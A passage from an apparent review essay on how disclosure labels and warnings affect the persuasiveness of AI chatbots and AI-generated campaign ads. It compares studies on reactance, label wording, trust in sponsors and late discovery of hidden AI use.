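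Persuasion knowledge therefore needs fewer extra assumptions than reactance does. A small amount of reactance could still have contributed, since the interval for the planned anger comparison extends to 0.27 points, nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. Ordinary distrust may also have contributed, because someone who learns that a speaker is hiding its purpose has good reason to doubt its statistics, whether or not she feels pressured. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not vary the quality of the arguments, so their results can't separate distrust from closer scrutiny.

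### Warnings with other content

One weakness of this experiment is that its intent disclosure combined the goal, the position, the method and the instruction to conceal, and any one of these could have produced most of the effect. The instruction to conceal seems especially likely to put people off, and an honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a similar reduction with a much less specific notice. It warned that AI models make mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that their answers may favour one side. Participants were not told whether the chatbot they were about to use had such a prompt. In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 used xAI's Grok 4.5 to discuss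 contested issues such as the death penalty and transgender people's use of bathrooms. The chatbot argued against the participant's view, or took a random side if the participant was near the middle.

Across both studies, the warnings reduced the chatbots' effect by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. Some participants in the second study were also told which side the chatbot would take, but this did not significantly increase the reduction. People evidently become harder to persuade even without seeing the hidden instructions. However, the general warning also combined two messages, one about possible persuasion and one about possible inaccuracy. The reduction was small in absolute terms. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, the warnings reduced opinion change by about 2 points out of 100.

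Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that the warning worked by making people suspicious of everything AI produces. Orchinik and Rand report no measure of anger or perceived threat to freedom, so their experiments are evidence that the warning had an effect, but they don't identify its cause.

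A chatbot can also become less persuasive when people believe it is biased against their party. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the chat, some participants read that the model was biased against their party. The strongest version of this message, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side, reduced the chat's corrective effect by 28%. These participants wrote more and argued more than the control group, but there was little sign that they became more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison attribute this to partisans defending their side. Reactance would also lead people to argue back, but a Democrat may dispute what she takes to be Republican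 propaganda without feeling that anyone is restricting her choice.

Some warnings about influence have worked less well. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored books. Without disclosure, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% when there was a warning and "Sponsored" labels. The difference was not significant, with a rough 95% interval from a fall of 12.5 percentage points to a rise of 1. When the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, 26.8% chose one, so active persuasion added about 34 points. The disclosure could have removed as much as a third of that increase without the experiment detecting it.

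After the experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let people keep their book or take a dollar instead. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion, including the group that had seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues call this psychological reactance, but they inferred it from the behaviour alone. People may instead have calmly decided that the book was worth less than they had thought.

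Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, studied political advertisements that matched a reader's personality. Across three studies, 1,767 people read British advertisements, and a pop-up on some of the matching ones warned that their style seemed tailored to the reader. Ratings of persuasiveness barely changed, and Carrella and colleagues concluded from equivalence tests that the pop-up had practically no effect.

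Their limit for "no effect", however, was a change of 0.126 on the five-point scale, which is generous because matching the advertisement to the reader had raised ratings by only 0.15 to 0.22. A pop-up could have cancelled more than half of that advantage and still have counted as having no effect. In the third study, it lowered ratings by 0.063, over a third of the advantage. Participants rated how persuasive they found the advertisements, so the studies cannot show whether anyone's political opinions changed.

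A warning can also lower people's opinion of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective, but they remained just as convinced that they were in the right in their personal conflict. They may have wanted to believe the flattery. A voter who hears arguments against her own view already wants to reject them, and a warning gives her an excuse to do so.

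### How far the halved effect might carry over

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which an earlier chatbot experiment had moved people strongly, but campaigns cannot be so selective. The intent disclosure reduced opinion change by 7.6 points in the more persuadable half of their 60 policies and by 6.2 points in the less persuadable half, but even that second half came from the more persuadable part of the original pool. Orchinik and Rand's second study is a useful check because they did not select its contested issues this way and still found a reduction.

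Like the older forewarning experiments, both projects showed everyone the notice. Even after seeing the card for ten seconds, only 79% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent group later recalled the disclosure of intent. The estimated reduction for those who did recall it was larger, at 8.6 points.

The experiments also paid participants and required them to complete two rounds of conversation before they could continue. Only four people left the survey while looking at the card that disclosed the intent to persuade, and those who stayed wrote slightly more messages than the control group. But a voter at home gives up no payment if she closes the window as soon as she reads that the chatbot is meant to change her opinion. She might do so out of irritation or because she has better things to do, and in either case the campaign would never get to make its argument.

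## How the wording of a label changes the response

Two very differently worded notices each roughly halved a chatbot's influence. Orchinik and Rand warned only that AI models "may present information in a biased or selective way", while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr stated outright what one particular chatbot was instructed to do. Neither notice told people how to respond, and on Brehm's account, whether a notice does so matters more than how alarming it sounds.

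A label can contain a command, such as "Do not let this chatbot influence your vote", or a description of the content, such as "AI-generated", "manipulated" or "false". It can also contain information readers can use, such as who is behind the message, why they sent it and how they made it.

Fransen and colleagues argue that a message threatens freedom when anything in it seems to impose a behaviour or an opinion on the audience. A command does this openly, so it should arouse the most reactance. The label "AI-generated" imposes neither, while "false" comes closer to imposing an opinion because whoever wrote the label has already drawn the conclusion for the reader. Facts about who is speaking and why should arouse the least reactance against the label itself, although they may reveal that the campaign is pressuring the reader.

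The AI notices in the European, American, Brazilian and Indian rules contain no commands, so research on commands is most useful for judging stronger labels that lawmakers, election authorities or platforms might write.

### How much a command might cost

Researchers have studied commanding wording, which they call freedom-threatening language, mostly in health campaigns. The researchers usually give everyone the same advice but tell some people they must follow it and others they could consider it.

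*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Commanding language raised anger by about 0.43 standard deviations (*r* = 0.21) and negative thoughts by about 0.35 (*r* = 0.17). People who were angrier or had more negative thoughts were less persuaded (*r* = −0.23 and −0.18). Stressing what people would lose by ignoring the advice, rather than what they would gain by following it, made no significant difference. Only a handful of studies made that comparison, but their results suggest that a gloomy tone alone doesn't arouse reactance.

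*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. The results generally fitted the expected sequence, in which commands make people feel their freedom is threatened, which provokes reactance and makes the message less persuasive. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes the link between reactance and weaker persuasion as consistent but relatively weak. The results also varied widely between experiments.

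Ma and colleagues sorted the threatening features of the messages into types, including:

- imperatives, such as "must" and "have to"
- absolute claims
- exclamation marks
- explicit statements that the reader has no choice

The milder messages used words such as "could" and "consider". According to Petrova, the number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. Many experimenters used several features at once, so it is hard to know which ones provoke the strongest reactions. An election authority that removed the exclamation mark from a label but kept "you must" might gain nothing.

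The correlations allow a rough estimate of how much persuasion a command costs. Multiplying the effect of commanding language on anger by the link between anger and persuasion gives:

0.21 × −0.23 ≈ −0.048

For correlations this small, *d* is almost exactly twice *r*, so *d* is about −0.1 here. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is a loss of about 2.4 points.

The same calculation for negative thoughts gives a loss of 1.5 points. Adding this to the loss from anger would count part of the effect twice, because people who get angry also tend to think of objections. If anger and negative thoughts correlate at 0.31, as they did in the data Rains collected, the combined loss is about 3 points. A chatbot that would otherwise move people 12 points would still move them about 9.

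This estimate is rough. The calculation assumes that anger and negative thoughts cause people to reject a message, but people who reject it for other reasons may also get angry at it, which would make the estimate too high. It also assumes that commands affect persuasion in no other way, and that correlations from different sets of studies can be combined. It applies results about flossing or drinking to politics, where people may care more about making up their own minds.

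Two experiments show how far a real case could depart from the estimate. Bessarabova (2010) found a boomerang effect on both attitudes and intentions when the threat to freedom was high, so commands sometimes do much more damage than 3 points. Krpan and Dolan, in *You Must Stay at Home!*, found the reverse during the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked British adults to pick an official recommendation they could follow better, such as washing their hands often, and then told some of them that they absolutely must follow it in every circumstance.

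In the study with 1,719 participants, this command raised perceived threat to autonomy from 2.56 to 4.71 on a seven-point scale. Yet people who read it intended to comply more than people who got no message, by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In a follow-up study with 1,969 participants, people who read the command intended to comply less than people who read a polite request stressing that nobody was obliged to. When Krpan and Dolan contacted the participants again on the third day, the groups did not differ in how well they said they had followed the advice. People can resent an order and still do what it asks, especially in an emergency, but an election notice is less urgent.

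### Warnings compared with information

A label can sound like advice without containing a command. In *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, Bushman (1998) offered 360 American students a taste of three cream cheeses, one of them full-fat. A third saw an information label, which for the full-fat cheese read "In this product, 90% of the calories come from fat." Another third saw the same sentence followed by a warning from the US Surgeon General that eating high-fat food increases the risk of heart disease. The rest saw no label.

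Students who saw the information label wanted the full-fat cheese less than students who saw no label (*d* = 0.27), while students who saw the warning wanted it about as much as those who saw no label. But when the students chose a cheese to eat, both labels led them to pick lower-fat ones, to almost the same extent.

Bushman concluded that people don't mind information about risks but dislike unwanted advice. The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. The difference in desire between the two labels was small (*d* = 0.18) and not quite statistically significant, and the warning did not make the cheese more attractive than no label did, so there was no boomerang effect. Bushman did not measure freedom threat, for fear that the questions would give away the purpose of the study. The warning also added an official's name and a personal health risk, and either could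 explain the difference.

In an earlier experiment, published in 1996, Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels drew viewers to violent television films more than information labels did, especially when the warning came from the Surgeon General. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, doubted that such results would hold outside the laboratory. Participants in the 1996 study read short descriptions of invented films, next to warnings printed in capitals and surrounded by asterisks. The label may have had an unusually large influence because participants had so little else to look at.

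Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren the covers of real films and games at actual size, with or without the small age and content symbols that such products normally carry. The symbols did not make the products more attractive. This was not a direct repeat of Bushman and Stack's work, because the participants were younger and the labels did not name an official. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust label experiments that give participants little else of interest to look at.

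Explaining a decision may also reduce reactance. In *Don't touch that dial*, Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023) asked 500 Americans to imagine owning a smart thermostat, then showed them a notification about a new temperature. Some read that the setting "might" change and others that it "must". For half the participants, the new temperature was two degrees below the lowest they had said they liked. Half also read one line giving the weather outside as the reason for the change.

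In a study of an imaginary thermostat, more authoritative wording, an unwelcome temperature and a missing reason all increased reactance. When the temperature was unwelcome, giving the reason reduced reactance and made people more willing to accept the change. The reason was only a temperature, a humidity reading and a wind speed, so even a minimal explanation may help. These findings may not apply to chatbots, because the thermostat was imaginary and, unlike a chatbot making an argument, a machine that sets the heating takes a decision away from its owner.

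More detailed labels can make people less favourable towards the sender. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI in social media, reviews research in which detailed disclosures about AI in news led readers to check sources more often, but also to trust the news less and subscribe less, even though they had said they preferred detail. It also reviews a study in which people responded better to an AI-generated news image when the outlet said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money. A campaign that used a synthetic voice to protect a whistleblower would probably benefit from explaining why, while one that did so to avoid paying an actor might not.

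Making a warning more severe may not make it more effective either. Ibrahim and colleagues tested both the banner warning that a chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong and a longer version, which added that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being. The longer version lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for the shorter one. Neither version significantly reduced the chatbot's influence.

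### "AI-generated", "manipulated" and "false"

Most of the labels lawmakers have chosen describe the content. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China to find out what people take such terms to mean (Eastwood, *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*). Each participant got one of nine terms and decided whether it applied to each of 20 kinds of content.

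People associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They associated "manipulated" and "deepfake" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" therefore changed its meaning substantially. People didn't closely associate "synthetic", "edited" or "not real" with either AI or deception, so the label "Synthetic Content", which India's election commission suggests, may not convey either one. Translation can also change a label's meaning, since Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement.

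Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared several terms in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, using social media posts with AI-generated images that fact-checkers had already found misleading. In the first of their two experiments, with 3,223 Americans, each label had a different heading and a short explanation. All the labels lowered belief in the posts' main claims, but how much depended on the wording.

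| Label | Change in belief (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| "False" | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |

The "Manipulated" label lowered belief significantly more than "AI-Generated" did, but the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. The AI label barely changed people's stated willingness to share the post, whereas the labels that did not mention AI reduced it.

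In the second experiment, with 4,356 people, Wittenberg and colleagues varied each part of the label separately. A label saying both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The two statements did not reinforce each other, and if anything, each had less effect when the other was present.

"Manipulated" probably lowered belief more than the other labels because people believed what the labels said, not because of reactance. Someone who resented being told what to think of an image would defend their freedom to believe it, so a label that aroused strong reactance against itself should have lowered belief less than the others, or even raised it. People were right to believe the labels, since every image in the study was misleading, but this also means the experiments can't show how "Manipulated" affects responses to an honest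 image.

An AI label can mislead readers when they have to guess how much of the work AI did. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, because they assumed AI had done everything. Readers were sceptical when the researchers defined "AI-generated" to mean that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Voters have to make the same guess when they read Florida's phrase "in whole or in part".

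*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, describes research that varied the tone, colour, icon, position and detail of labels. Every version convinced people that AI had made or edited the content, but how far they trusted the label depended on its design. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), a researcher who compared Michigan's "manipulated" label with Florida's AI label says that wording also affected how people responded to campaign videos.

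### Phrases that stress the reader's freedom

When researchers test reminders that people are free to choose, they most often add them to requests. For example, a person asking strangers for bus fare adds, "But you are free to accept or refuse."

*The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments involving 19,528 participants. On average, the phrase increased compliance by 0.44 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.51. It worked best face to face.

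However, Fillon and colleagues judged only seven of the studies to be at low risk of bias. The average effect in those seven was 0.11, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.40, so the phrase may do nothing. They also estimated that few of the published results would replicate.

Even if the phrase works, its effect on a political label would depend on who seems to be speaking. If "The choice is yours" seems to come from the campaign, it might make the driver less defensive and the chatbot more persuasive. In an official notice, the same words might stop her resenting the notice. Compliance with a small request is also a poor measure of a change of opinion, because people often give a stranger a coin just to be polite. Adding the phrase to a label would do little harm, but there is no good reason to expect a large effect.

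### Whom the reader blames

In the health experiments, the command was part of the persuasive message, so people who resisted the command also resisted the message. If an official notice orders the driver to resist a chatbot, reactance against the notice would make the chatbot more persuasive. The estimated 2 to 3 points would then reduce the protection the notice gives her.

Research on censorship supports this possibility. In 1971 Ashmore and colleagues reported that people moved towards a position when a censor blocked a message supporting it, whether or not they had already agreed with the position. The researchers attributed this shift to reactance against the censor. But a general dislike of censors might also explain it, and labels differ from censorship because they leave the message in place.

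The more recent evidence suggests that people mostly blame whoever sent the message. In the chatbot experiment, the intent disclosure made people think worse of the campaign's methods, but the AI-identity label did not. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean reactance, but a campaign can't count on voters to excuse it just because the law required the label.

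The effect of naming an official body on the notice is less clear. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, a study of nutrition advice, notes that early research on reactance found worse reactions to more credible sources, but that later results have been inconsistent. It also points out that advice can feel like pressure when people sense an intention to correct them. An electoral commission's name might therefore make a bare fact more believable but a warning about how to vote more irritating.

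Voters could also resent the state for requiring labels at all. People with high trait reactance seem the most likely to react this way. They might ignore the label or complain about the government without changing their view of the message.

An experimenter could separate these possibilities by showing all participants the same notice and varying only the last line, such as "The campaign chose to provide this notice", "The law requires this notice" or "The electoral commission wrote this notice". The experimenter would then ask participants who, if anyone, was trying to make their decision for them. The standard freedom-threat items refer only to "the message", which participants could take to mean either the campaign's argument or the label.

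### One label, written three ways

Suppose Clear Streets, the campaign for the congestion charge, has a chatbot that moves people 12 points towards the charge when there is no notice. An election authority is considering three notices for the top of the chat window.

> WARNING! This is an AI. You must not let it influence your vote.

This wording contains an imperative and an exclamation mark, so it should increase freedom threat and anger. It also alerts people that the chatbot may influence them, which probably reduces the chatbot's effect. If that alert alone would halve the effect to 6 points, resentment of the command might push it back up to 8 or 9. That estimate is based on health messages and assumes that people resent the notice. Some might resent Clear Streets instead, and the effect would then fall below 6 points. Nobody seems to have tested a command like this on a political chatbot.

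> AI-generated content. This content could mislead people.

The first sentence should change little, because people already know they are talking to a chatbot. The second resembles a label that lowered belief in misleading images, so it may make people doubt the chatbot's figures, probably without much anger. That doubt might not change their opinion of the charge, since people in the experiment on flattering chatbots became less trusting but were influenced just as much. Researchers still need to test this wording on accurate political arguments.

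> You are talking to an AI run by Clear Streets. It will argue for the congestion charge and may leave out points against it. You can ask for its sources or end the chat at any time.

This version has no commands, and it tells the driver who is speaking, what the aim is, what the likely weakness is and what can be done about it. Tests of intent disclosures so far suggest that the chatbot's effect would fall to about 6 points, with little increase in anger. But those disclosures also mentioned manipulation or hidden instructions, so a notice about an honest chatbot might reduce the chatbot's effect less. The notice's last sentence may add nothing, given the weak evidence on reminders of choice. We also don't know whether people would still read a notice this long after seeing it twenty times.

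If these predictions are right, the most informative notice would weaken the chatbot more than the one ordering people to resist it.

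## What a label costs the candidate or campaign

Clear Streets would also have to consider how each notice affects its reputation. Campaigns need donations, volunteers and votes, so a sponsor penalty can hurt them even when no one changes their mind about the issue. The penalty could be an indirect form of reactance, or simply disapproval of what the campaign did.

### Contact from a person or a chatbot

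Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured this kind of penalty in early 2026, in an experiment with 1,800 people in the UK and 1,800 in the US. Participants first named a political or social issue that mattered to them, most often the cost of living, immigration, healthcare or climate change. On average, they rated its importance above 6 out of 7. They then read a short description of a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk about it.

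The description featured either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and the contact was either informational or persuasive. In the informational versions, the campaigner or chatbot would share information and answer questions, "leaving it to you what to do with this information". In the persuasive versions, they would use persuasion techniques to change the participant's opinion and adapt their arguments to what the participant said. Participants only imagined the contact, then rated it on several 7-point scales.

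Three of the questions came from Dillard and Shen's freedom-threat scale. Four others were about the organisation, including whether it was untrustworthy and whether it harmed its own cause.

| Outcome (1–7) | Persuading rather than informing, US | Persuading rather than informing, UK | AI rather than human, US | AI rather than human, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
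| Freedom threat | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid such campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

Persuasive intent raised perceived threat to freedom by about half a standard deviation in each country, while AI raised it by 0.11 standard deviations in the US and 0.17 in the UK. People thought slightly worse of the organisation for using AI than for trying to persuade them. Judging by the published intervals, chance could explain that difference in either country, though only just in the US.

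Willingness to take part hardly changed. It averaged 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, below the midpoint of 4. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people were already so reluctant to talk to a campaign they disagreed with that their willingness could not fall much further. British participants who tend to avoid political conversations were an exception. They responded more favourably to a chatbot, relative to a human, than other participants did.

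A campaign that judged its chatbot by how many people replied might therefore see no problem. Yet participants who read about a chatbot were more likely to say they would avoid, ignore or block campaigns that commonly worked this way. Both answers are about imagined behaviour, so only a test with real messages could show which one people act on.

### How the two penalties combine

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch predicted that the two penalties would reinforce each other, making the combined penalty for a machine trying to persuade larger than their sum. This happened in neither country. In the US, the penalties seem to have simply added together. In the UK, they partly overlapped on four of the six measures, including opinion of the organisation.

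The averages implied by the estimates make this easier to see. Higher numbers mean a worse opinion of the organisation.

| Described contact | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Human, informing | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Human, persuading | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| AI, informing | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| AI, persuading | 4.8 | 4.9 |

A chatbot that only offered information damaged the organisation's reputation at least as much as a human who openly tried to persuade people. If that holds for real campaigns, a charity whose chatbot explains the candidates' positions has as much reason to worry about its reputation as Clear Streets does, and perhaps more, because people would otherwise have thought well of it.

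Jungherr and Rauchfleisch explain the British overlap by arguing that people who have already judged a contact harshly for being persuasive have less room to disapprove further when they learn that a machine would conduct it. They suggest that Americans, who live through longer campaigns with more frequent contact, see persuasion as more normal. The scale itself can't have limited the ratings, since even the worst average was more than two points from the top.

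Suspicion of the chatbot could also explain the overlap. If people believed a campaigner's promise to leave the decision to them but doubted a chatbot's, the informational chatbot would look almost as bad as the persuasive one. At the end of the survey, only 60% of Americans and 54% of Britons in the informational groups correctly recalled that the contact was informational. The main results held when Jungherr and Rauchfleisch adjusted for people who misremembered what they had read, but that adjustment does not test whether people distrusted the chatbot more than the campaigner.

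### Reactance and a broken norm

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute the penalty for persuasion mainly to reactance and the penalty for AI mainly to a broken norm about who should speak for a campaign. Their best evidence is that persuasive intent had the larger effect on freedom threat, while AI had the larger effect on agreement that campaigns should not operate this way. AI raised that agreement by 0.37 standard deviations in the US and 0.36 in the UK, compared with 0.21 and 0.28 for persuasive intent. They had not planned this comparison in advance, but both countries showed the same pattern.

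A rough calculation supports them on AI. Suppose that all the damage persuasive intent did to the organisation's reputation came from freedom threat. In the US, each point of threat would then have cost the organisation:

0.38 / 0.87 ≈ 0.44 points

Even if reactance accounted for the whole penalty for persuasion, the 0.19-point rise in threat from AI would explain only 0.08 points of AI's 0.55-point penalty. The same calculation for the UK explains 0.14 of 0.48 points, so reactance would account for less than a third of the AI penalty in either case.

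It is harder to say whether the rest comes from a norm about campaigning. People who saw AI as risky penalised the organisation more for using it. In the US, the AI penalty was about 0.76 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average and 0.42 for someone one standard deviation less worried. In the UK, the figures were about 0.67 and 0.27. The risk questions covered unemployment, loss of control, military escalation and threats to humanity, none of which has much to do with canvassing. Some of the penalty may therefore reflect a general unease about AI that would affect any organisation with a chatbot. Testing this would require a comparison with a non-political chatbot, such as a bank's.

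The evidence that the penalty for persuasion is due to reactance is weaker than the large effect on freedom threat suggests. The informational descriptions ended by assuring people that the decision was theirs, while the persuasive ones added pressure and left out that reminder. Evidence on such reminders is poor, but the omission could explain some of the 0.8-point gap, though probably not most of it. The persuasive descriptions also mentioned techniques and tailored arguments, so some people who reported pressure may only have been repeating what they had read, as with the chatbot's intent disclosure.

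The experiment also measured only the perception that comes before reactance, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch didn't ask about anger or counterarguing. Brehm's theory predicts that people react more strongly when they care more or disagree more, but the experiment couldn't test this because almost everyone cared a great deal and every campaign took the opposing side.

The more important limitation for disclosure rules is that the experiment compared a chatbot with a human, not a labelled chatbot with an unlabelled one. A notice could impose roughly the full AI penalty on the campaign if voters would otherwise have taken the chatbot for a volunteer. It should do little harm if they already knew it was a chatbot, just as the AI label did little harm in the later chatbot experiment.

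### Labels on campaign videos

Viewers of a video are less likely to know that AI was involved, so a label gives them more new information. Before the 2024 American election, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested labels by showing over 1,000 people advertisements for invented candidates in invented county commission races, set in real districts. Some carried Michigan's "manipulated" label, some carried Florida's AI label and some had no label. The candidate was a Republican, a Democrat or someone with no clear party.

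The labels hurt the candidates who made the advertisements. Brennen told Marketplace that the effects were "honestly pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed the labels. Michigan's label doesn't mention AI, so viewers who saw it tended to assume that someone had used video editing. A candidate who has to use that wording may therefore be hurt more by suspicion of tampering than by the use of AI.

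Brennen's team did not expect the effect of a label to depend on party as it did. Viewers gave lower ratings to labeled candidates from their own party and to those with no party, but not necessarily to those from the other party. Reactance theory would more naturally predict the reverse, because people have more reason to defend their opinions against an opponent. Brennen's explanation is that viewers already rated the other party's candidates so low that a label could not reduce the ratings much further. That makes the result poor evidence against reactance, though it doesn't support the theory either.

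Labeling an attack advertisement lowered viewers' opinion of the attacker and left their opinion of the target unchanged. Without a label, viewers rated the two about equally. With the label, as Brennen put it in Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* (2024), the attacked candidate was "more trustworthy, more appealing" than the one who had made the advertisement. But the label did not repair any harm the attack had already done to the target, which should worry anyone who wants labels to protect the victims of deepfakes.

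The experiment took place early in the use of AI in campaigns, and voters who have since seen many more such videos may react differently. A more recent test comes from the charitable foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the trade body for people who run American campaigns. AAPC's *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026), which announced a presentation of the results in March 2026, describes a controlled study of how a disclaimer's presence, size and language affect voters' trust.

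Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a study in which researchers made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, using the same script. One version used no AI, and the other used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups watched each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions from moment to moment.

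Approval of the message fell sharply as soon as the notice appeared, and viewers became more distrustful even when the advertisement contained no AI. This is the study's most valuable result because it separates the effect of the notice from the effect of any oddities in synthetic footage. Larger type reduced trust, but many viewers missed the notice when the type was smaller. People more familiar with AI were less likely to report losing trust.

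The size of the penalty remains unclear. Campaigns & Elections gives neither a sample size nor a figure for the drop, so "sharply" is hard to compare with Brennen's "pretty small". Both descriptions may be accurate, because a moment-by-moment measure catches a dip that could fade before the advertisement ends, whereas Brennen's team asked for ratings afterwards. The reported drop also concerns the message more than the candidate, so it is only indirect evidence of a penalty for the sponsor.

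The notice may have been more damaging than most because it contains the word "manipulated", which lowered belief more than "AI-Generated" did in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. The study nonetheless calls it the "least descriptive and most generic" form that state laws require. California's label avoids "manipulated", so it might hurt a candidate less.

The consultants also have an interest in the result. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 members, found AI use growing rapidly, and the association had warned members in AAPC's *October 17 2024 Advocacy News* (2024) that labelling requirements might limit the impact of AI advertisements. Julie Sweet, its director of advocacy, presents the study as a warning to policymakers. None of this makes the findings wrong, and Brennen's team, which had no such stake, found an effect in the same direction.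 (The university and the association did work together on something else, an archive of AI in campaigns that Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, describe.)

The interest matters more for how the consultants interpret their results. Once the notice appeared, viewers paid more attention and examined the advertisement more closely, which the study calls a "cognitive speed bump". A lawmaker who wanted voters to think twice about AI content could describe the same behaviour as the label working. The behaviour also looks more like persuasion knowledge than reactance, although Campaigns & Elections mentions no measure of anger or perceived threat to freedom that could settle which it was.

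Labels may not hurt commercial advertisers in the same way. According to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*, the research company MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video ads. All four made viewers more aware that AI was involved, and none lowered any measure of ad performance. The contrast fits the idea that people hold campaigns to a stricter norm than businesses. But advertisers and candidates may care about different measures, and this study deserves the same caution as the consultants' study because it comes from the industry that its findings reassure.

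### Early disclosure and late discovery

A campaign that expects a label to reduce voters' trust has a reason not to disclose its use of AI. Whether it benefits from staying silent depends partly on what happens if voters find out anyway. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues, 2025) tested this with health messages in December 2024.

Researchers showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. Every group saw the same posts, which, as far as the researchers knew, people at the CDC had made. One group saw the posts as they were, and another saw them with a notice denying any use of AI. Two more groups saw a badge and a caption stating that AI had either "generated" or "edited" the message. The last group saw no notice, but after the final post they read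 that the CDC had decided not to disclose its use of AI for posts like these and that journalists had discovered it.

Early disclosure changed trust in the CDC by only −0.01 points on a 7-point scale, while late discovery lowered it by 0.51 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. Late discovery also made the CDC seem less transparent than early disclosure did, but early disclosure did not make it seem significantly more transparent than saying nothing.

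People who saw an early AI notice rated the posts 0.18 points less credible and answered fewer questions about them correctly. Long and colleagues describe the drop in correct answers as learning 17% less, which overstates it. In their statistical model, the *odds* of a correct answer fell by 17%, which lowers the average score of 6.3 out of 8 by about a quarter of one question.

The late group learned that the CDC had used AI, that it had chosen to hide this, and that journalists had caught it. They learned all of this just before rating the agency, in a plain statement that was much harder to overlook than a badge, so some of the half-point loss may reflect how prominent the news was. Concealment is still the most natural explanation for most of the loss, since the early groups also learned about the AI and trusted the CDC no less.

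A companion experiment with 997 people found a similar pattern. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) reports preliminary results in which crediting AI in an article's byline did not significantly harm credibility, but revealing concealed AI use afterwards damaged the credibility of both the article and its source.

The CDC differs from a campaign in ways that could change the result. People initially rated their trust in the CDC at about 5.6 out of 7. A candidate whom viewers already distrust has less trust to lose, but also has rivals eager to expose a hidden deepfake. Early disclosure may also do more harm in politics. A health agency breaks few expectations when it uses AI to design a poster about sunburn, but voters watch a candidate's video partly to see the candidate.

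### Lower ratings and lost votes

A lower rating does not necessarily lose a campaign votes. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke divided 1,985 Americans into four groups. One group read examples of campaigns using AI to deceive people, another read about using it to run internal operations, a third read about using it to reach voters, and the fourth was a control group. People disapproved of the deception and saw it as breaking norms, but reading about it did not reduce their support for the party involved or their trust in the election.

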